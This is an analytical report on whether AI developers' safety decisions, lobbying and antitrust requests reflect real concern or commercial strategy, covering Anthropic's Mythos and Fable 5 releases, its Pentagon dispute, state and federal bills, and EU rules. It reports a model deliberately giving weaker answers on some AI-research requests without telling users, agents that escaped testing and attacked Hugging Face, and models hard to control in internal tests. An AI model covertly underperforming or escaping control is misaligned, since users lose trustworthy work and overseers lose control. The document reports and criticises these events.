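In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in stages over the rest of the year. A blog essay, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team, whose director, Jack Clark, argued for it publicly. Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both men later co-founded Anthropic.

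OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no product to sell. The delay barely harmed rivals, since others could build a similar model, and two graduate students released their own version that August. It also didn't slow OpenAI's research, and the company described the much larger GPT-3 the following year. The decision did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention. Even a modest hope of publicity would be reason enough to give up so little, so the decision fits the strategy view as well as it fits real concern.

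### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic had far more to lose in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and offered it to only about forty companies. It said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser. The selected companies joined Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. On 9 June Anthropic put a newer model, Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model without some of those safeguards, only to trusted partners. Anthropic also gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

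By late May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone had raised that by a tenth, each month of waiting would have cost the company almost $400 million in revenue. People who doubt this was a sacrifice suggest that Anthropic wanted publicity or lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

Publicity can explain the dramatic announcement. While Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors and confirmed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Tech Trenches acknowledges that this timing doesn't prove intent. Publicity is a weaker explanation for the two-month wait, because investors impressed by a powerful model would presumably also have liked the revenue from selling it.

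Anthropic was short of computing power by June at the latest. According to a news summary on xskill, it included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June and planned to charge for usage after that because capacity was limited. If Anthropic was equally short in April, selling Mythos Preview widely would have taken chips away from other customers, so withholding it cost less than the figure above.

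But a shortage can't explain why Anthropic sold one model to everybody in June and restricted another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, so they should need about the same computing power to answer a question. The difference between them was the safeguards. Anthropic divided the next model the same way in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

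The danger from hacking explains this division better. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had previously sold to the public, on tests of writing programs that exploit security flaws. Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its safeguards route them to that model. Even Thompson could believe the company's caution was justified.

The safeguards also made Fable a worse product. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 84.3%, because about a fifth of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on the weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored as high as 83.4%, so the safeguards cut Anthropic's lead from 4.6 percentage points to 0.9. To run the safeguards, Anthropic stored customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it suspected a violation.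 The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason. Anthropic accepted that drawback in June but later retreated.

Real concern about hacking is therefore the best explanation for the restrictions, though Anthropic surely welcomed the publicity and probably lost less revenue because it was already short of computing power. The restrictions also hurt customers outside the programme and made Mythos harder for rivals to distil. An unauthorised group still reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced it, which suggests weak security more than insincere concern about hacking.

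### The Pentagon's terms

A few weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted a different kind of loss. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

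Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them. But Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor technically enforce its terms, so it would have had to trust the military to obey the contractual limits it was defending.

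On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and every other federal agency from working with it. Alternatively, he threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

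The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

OpenAI, which announced its own agreement within hours, accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. The two companies' limits looked similar, but Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law allowed.

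Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and it has won in one and lost in the other.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Temporarily blocks the government's measures | Declines to suspend the separate label it is reviewing |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | |
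| 25 September | | Upholds the label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had dropped their main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military installed them. They had also kept negotiating with the company after punishing it, telling it "we are very close here", and were discussing how to use Mythos. Lin concluded that people who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

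The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that this reasoning gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

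For now, the September ruling supports the department's exclusion of Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The August ruling rejected the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The practical effect may be broader than the legal one, because lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

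The military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The threatened penalties were much larger, because they could reach every company that sold to the military. In April the Washington judges called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as MeriTalk reported, but Lin found that the measures threatened to cripple the company. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly that spring, though the company could not have been sure of that in February.

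This makes the refusal the strongest costly signal in Anthropic's record. Hegseth had told the company what it would lose, and the loss would help its rivals. Anthropic could hope that staff and customers would admire the decision, as many did, but their support was much less certain than the penalty. A commercially minded company could have taken OpenAI's course, but Anthropic had a special reason not to, because giving way would have damaged its reputation for principle more than it damaged OpenAI's.

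The refusal is still weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a dangerous model of its own. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in the same month, and a company can care deeply about surveillance and autonomous weapons yet be unwilling to fall behind in AI. Its example also didn't spread as the race-to-the-top view would predict. OpenAI adopted some of Anthropic's language but signed the terms Anthropic had refused. The refusal didn't slow military AI either, because the department had other suppliers.

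### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Anthropic's next controversial restriction, in June, cost it much less and affected other developers. One paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic would make the model less useful for some AI-development work. Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limit covered requests about building frontier language models, including pretraining systems, systems for training across many chips, and chip design. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. For hacking and biology requests, by contrast, Anthropic told users when it switched them to Opus 4.8.

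Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that recent models could accelerate their own development, and said it was worried about speeding up AI as a whole. It was especially worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe the danger was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it expected the limit to stop those most willing to break that rule.

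Within hours, researchers were accusing Anthropic of sabotage. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Ball also said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His objection carried weight because he did not habitually oppose Anthropic, and because some safety experts who usually agreed with the company made similar complaints.

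Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made a fuller case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict help with hacking and biology, even if the filters were annoying. But he called a model that became less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", because it misled the person relying on it. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter for AI research too, and concluded that the company was quietly entrenching its market position. He also thought researchers outside the leading companies made AI safer by studying it independently, so weakening their tools would harm safety.

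Lambert's objection to secrecy is hard to answer. If a researcher asks for help with an experiment and gets poor code, the experiment may fail for a reason the researcher can't discover. Even users whose requests never triggered the limit could no longer be sure that a bad answer was unintended.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while refusing to help others do the same, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's advantage would grow. This objection would apply even to an open limit. The larger rivals, OpenAI and Google, were partly protected because they had strong models of their own, but academics, start-ups and developers of open models had fewer alternatives. The limit was therefore poorly designed to slow the companies closest to automating AI research, including Anthropic.

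Anthropic had some grounds for its concern. In the same system card, it reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own progress, but only a few weeks later METR thought the company's models might have reached that point. Anthropic was also thinking about competition, since it called the hidden limits "competitive use safeguards" in one of the card's headings. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz saw nothing wrong with a company refusing to help its competitors, whether for safety or for profit. He objected to the secrecy, which he called a serious mistake.

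Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the release and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can test it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, interrupt fewer legitimate requests and be ready sooner. By Anthropic's own account, it had chosen secrecy partly to launch quickly. Delaying Fable until a visible safeguard was ready would have been a clearer sacrifice for safety.

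The replacement openly switches a restricted request to Opus 4.8 or, when another program is using the model, refuses the request and gives a reason. This version costs Anthropic more because it interrupts more harmless work. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user described losing access to Fable while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

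The original limit was very weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere about safety. If the affected requests brought in revenue in proportion to their number, they were worth about $14 million a year to a company with annualized revenue of $47 billion. A small delay to a serious competitor could have been worth more than that. A company with no interest in safety would therefore have had reason to adopt the same limit, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic's safety argument was false. Public pressure ended the secrecy in two days, but Anthropic kept the restriction on its competitors.

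### Models kept for internal use

A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff. Axios reported (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 24 November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that the more powerful models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

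The companies give up sales of their best products, but they can still use the models to write code, run experiments and develop the next generation. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic reported in June that its own model wrote more than 80% of the code the company shipped. If an internal model doubled the speed of a company's research, keeping it private for six months would give the company a year's progress at the old rate, while its rivals would have had no chance to buy the model or distil it.

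Secrecy can increase the company's advantage, because competitors and regulators can't easily tell how far ahead it is, and outside evaluators may not be free to publish their findings about internal models. Keeping a model private also doesn't remove all of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's testing, before any customer could have misused them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

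Withholding a model from customers prevents outsiders from misusing it, and lost sales eventually leave a company with less money for chips. But safety researchers need access to a powerful model to learn how to control it. A company could let staff use the model for safety research but not for building a stronger one. This would preserve the safety benefit while giving up more of the company's advantage, making it a more convincing signal than a delayed release. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack was closer to this, because the company lost research time as well as possible sales.

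The table compares the decisions.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Who else lost | What it gained | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Almost nothing | Researchers who wanted the full model | Publicity | Strategy, though real concern is possible |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Perhaps two months of wider sales | Customers outside the programme; rivals hoping to distil it | Publicity; time to build safeguards | Restraint: it gave up sales but not research speed |
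| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Up to $200 million and much other government-related business | Agencies that relied on Claude | Admiration from the public and staff | Race to the top for the sacrifice, but OpenAI did not follow |
| Anthropic covertly limits Fable 5 | About 0.03% of traffic, and some trust | Smaller developers and independent researchers | A possible delay to competitors; an earlier launch | Strategy |
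| Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models internal | Sales of those models | Customers; rivals hoping to distil them | Faster research, hidden from competitors | Restraint: they gave up sales before speed |

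## Who gains from the rules that AI companies ask for

A company that asks for a safety law may be trying to commit itself to safety or to burden its competitors. We can test a rule for regulatory capture by asking whether it requires anything new of the company that wants it, whether it burdens smaller rivals more, and whether the company supported it when a stricter version was possible. A company can also capture regulation without hurting any competitor, by getting a weak rule passed to replace a tougher one.

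### What a revenue threshold changes

Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $20 million a year in audits, staff and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40% and might not survive. The law would therefore protect the larger company from smaller competitors, even if that wasn't its purpose.

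If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company pays nothing until its revenue has grown tenfold. The cost is then 4% of its revenue, still 20 times the larger company's share. So the threshold protects start-ups better than it protects serious challengers, though a challenger that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the extra $20 million. A revenue threshold can also exempt a laboratory that has billions from investors but few customers, even if its models are dangerous.

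### Four state bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire outside auditors. The bill would have covered the leading companies but not most start-ups, yet most of the leading companies opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also sent letters objecting to the bill, and Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with all three, supported it.

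In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, so Lansing's statement that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill is incomplete. Anthropic wanted the state to penalise companies for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and it objected to a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made some of these changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

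Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 as legislators weakened it, which one would expect from a company protecting itself. But it still ended up more favourable than OpenAI, Google or Meta to the bill, which would have bound all four companies. Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore preferred laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing.

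California passed such a law in September 2025. SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires frontier developers of any size to report serious incidents. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.002% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, and said the bill would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. The law therefore required Anthropic to change little, though it made those practices harder to abandon.

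Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want disclosure from all AI companies. In passages of its share filing that Lansing reproduces, it told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. A law requiring all of them to disclose would reduce that disadvantage and would also benefit the public.

An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Amodei told Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published the amendments it asked for. Regulatory capture does not easily explain support for a stricter rule than legislators would accept.

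In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have added little to its obligations. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to override state rules on frontier AI. After Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, Meta called it a positive step.

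New York weakened the RAISE Act before enacting it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies, which suggests Anthropic wasn't trying to burden them. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, called the bill unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's law, with a $500 million revenue threshold and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported that version.

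Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass it, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An audit is more demanding than a published framework, so Anthropic's support for the Illinois law is better evidence that it will accept rules that bind it. *Wired* reported in April that OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Anthropic opposed that bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

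| State bill | Main duty | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; outside audits | Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta objected |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance; Meta welcomed it after signature |
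| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Anthropic criticised the stricter version; Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final one |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Anthropic supported it |

The bills put their heaviest duties on large developers, and most of those developers opposed the strictest bill. This doesn't fit the simple accusation that large AI companies use safety laws to crush start-ups. OpenAI and Google acted more like companies trying to avoid regulation than companies trying to impose it on others. Anthropic sought rules for itself, but it already came close to meeting most of them.

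### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By June 2026 Amodei wanted more than disclosure. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outsiders test them and that the government have the power to block any model with unacceptable risks. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it to defined standards under government inspection.

Anthropic was also showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the main restriction on the government was that it could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model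 evading its developer's control.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that these figures came from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and report, while the draft used them to limit when the government could act, which is much more demanding. The Hugging Face incident alarmed Amodei enough that he called for a slowdown, but it did little damage, and an official might have struggled to prove that it met the draft's standard.

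The procedure for blocking a model was also demanding. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm of blocking the model to its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

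The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, whereas Amodei's essay described evaluators inspected by the government. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

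The draft would have changed state law the most. It would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the three laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped pass, though it left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department couldn't have tightened the standards. Only Congress could have, and it was moving slowly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators had just blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

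Stricter proposals than Anthropic's draft were available. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also override state frontier laws, but unlike Anthropic's draft, it includes standards and licences for evaluators. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a legal duty of care. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, criticising an earlier House draft, said a national law "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a sensible standard for such bargains.

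Anthropic's draft did not clearly meet that standard, though it is the closest thing to regulatory capture in the company's record. It would have protected Anthropic more from stronger regulation than from competitors. Commercial interest could explain this, but so could the events of the previous eight months, when the government blacklisted Anthropic and forced it to withdraw two models. The company had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. The draft also improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

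In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the danger of government abuse seriously but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. He argued that officials must be able to take a dangerous model down immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. He noted that officials had already used export controls this way against Fable 5, and that a formal procedure would at least let a company challenge such a decision quickly.

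Cimino defended the draft as a translation of ideas Anthropic had already published, and said that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left state regulation untouched. He promised to revise the passage on state laws, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. By November, Amodei wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position or the company had been willing to accept much stronger rules than it first asked for.

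### Political spending

The largest known political donations from the AI industry have gone mainly to groups that want less state regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. The committee wants one national policy in place of many state laws. When Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the committee chose him as its first target. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own political groups to support industry-friendly state candidates.

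Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Anthropic was funding a campaign for regulation that would apply to itself, against much better-funded opponents. Its draft bill, which came eight months later, is hard to reconcile with the position it had paid to promote.

These donations count against the theory that leading companies want regulation to keep competitors out. If Meta and OpenAI's president had thought strict safety laws would protect their market position, they would have had reason to fund the laws' supporters. They evidently expected to gain more from lighter rules. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so fear of rules that burden small companies could explain its spending, but that fear was a weak reason to oppose the RAISE Act, which exempted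 them.

Anthropic has warned investors that the rules it advocates could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice, because a company loses little by listing a risk in a prospectus. The $20 million is better evidence, though the sum is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

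Amodei's plan for developers to coordinate the pace of AI development raises a different legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement between competitors to limit output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, which means they condemn it without considering the companies' reasons.

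The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. Each could instead sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who tells developers to stop when a model fails a test. This is easier to defend but still risky. A formal pact among the developers carries the most legal risk. Felstead points out that commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

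Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a developer that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

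The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would protect companies that share information and help each other with listed dangers, including weapons, theft by hostile states, loss of control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

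The companies would not need the department's approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test or was likely to increase the listed dangers overall.

These protections have a gap. The bill states that its permission to share information does not allow price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat this for agreements to delay. The purpose test should rule out most such abuses, though extending the list to these agreements would be simple. The department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn that an agreement existed.

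*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits.

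Developers could abuse an antitrust exemption. Suppose three of them each spend an extra $1 billion a year to release models faster, only because the others do. If they agreed to slow down, each would save that money, but customers would wait longer for better products. The companies would profit even if the delay made nobody safer.

But an agreement among three leaders doesn't bind other companies, so a start-up or a Chinese developer could catch up during a voluntary pause. That makes a pause a poor way to keep out competitors. Joint action against distillation would protect the leaders better, since it would make their models harder to copy. The Senate bill covers both, and a company could support it mainly for the action against distillation. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*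 (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). In its statement, Google praised the sharing of threat intelligence and work on common standards, but didn't mention delays. The other endorsers included the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which have all criticised AI companies.

Supporters answer that antitrust law is already preventing useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors work through an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article compares the bill to a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators had announced a year earlier that such sharing was generally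 legal, but their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law.

Others think a new antitrust exemption would go too far. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

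Asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption is less suspicious than Ferguson suggested, because companies might need the exemption until Congress passes a law. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The companies would have less control over when they stopped and for how long. A developer that wanted to slow down for safety should accept that loss of control, while one that wanted the exemption for its own advantage would probably resist it.

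## Whether governments' safety programmes serve national advantage

The strategy view also applies to governments, because they compete with each other. A government can use safety programmes to attract industry, set standards that foreign companies must follow, and restrict its rivals. On this view, it will support safety while that helps the country and abandon it when the two conflict.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021) that countries competing to develop AI would also compete to regulate it. Good rules reduce harm, but they can also improve a country's position in the wider race by clarifying for companies what the law allows and making the public more willing to use AI. A country that regulates early may persuade others to copy its rules, which spares its companies from adapting to foreign rules. But governments can also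 compete by offering companies lax rules.

The European Union has the most practice at exporting its rules. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in Europe must follow EU law, and they often find it cheaper to follow it everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other countries also copy EU laws. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that the EU's 2016 privacy law became a template for other jurisdictions and gave the EU a leading position in technology regulation.

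Some European AI rules have more effect outside Europe than others. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and European law requires $10 million of safety tests. No developer would train a second, untested model for the rest of the world, so people everywhere benefit from the tests. But a developer can easily switch off a single feature for European users, so a ban on that feature may change nothing elsewhere. A developer can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with a new Llama model in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

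People who doubt the strategy view argue that shared danger gives even rivals a reason to cooperate. Borders will not stop a group of AI agents that hijacks computers, or a disease designed with a chatbot's help. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communication line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while continuing their arms race.

A selfish government should help a rival become safer when:

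q × L > a

Here q is the reduction in the chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster, L is what that disaster would cost the helping country, and a is the competitive advantage it gives away. If L is $10 trillion and a warning about a faulty safeguard lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10,000, the warning is worth $1 billion to the country that sends it. The rival learns little that would help it compete, so a is small and the warning makes sense. Advanced chips would help it far more. A government could therefore share warnings and withhold chips for the same reason, and neither act would show how much it cared about safety. Cases in which a country gave up some of its advantage for safety are better evidence of that.

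### What the European Union delayed

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
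| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

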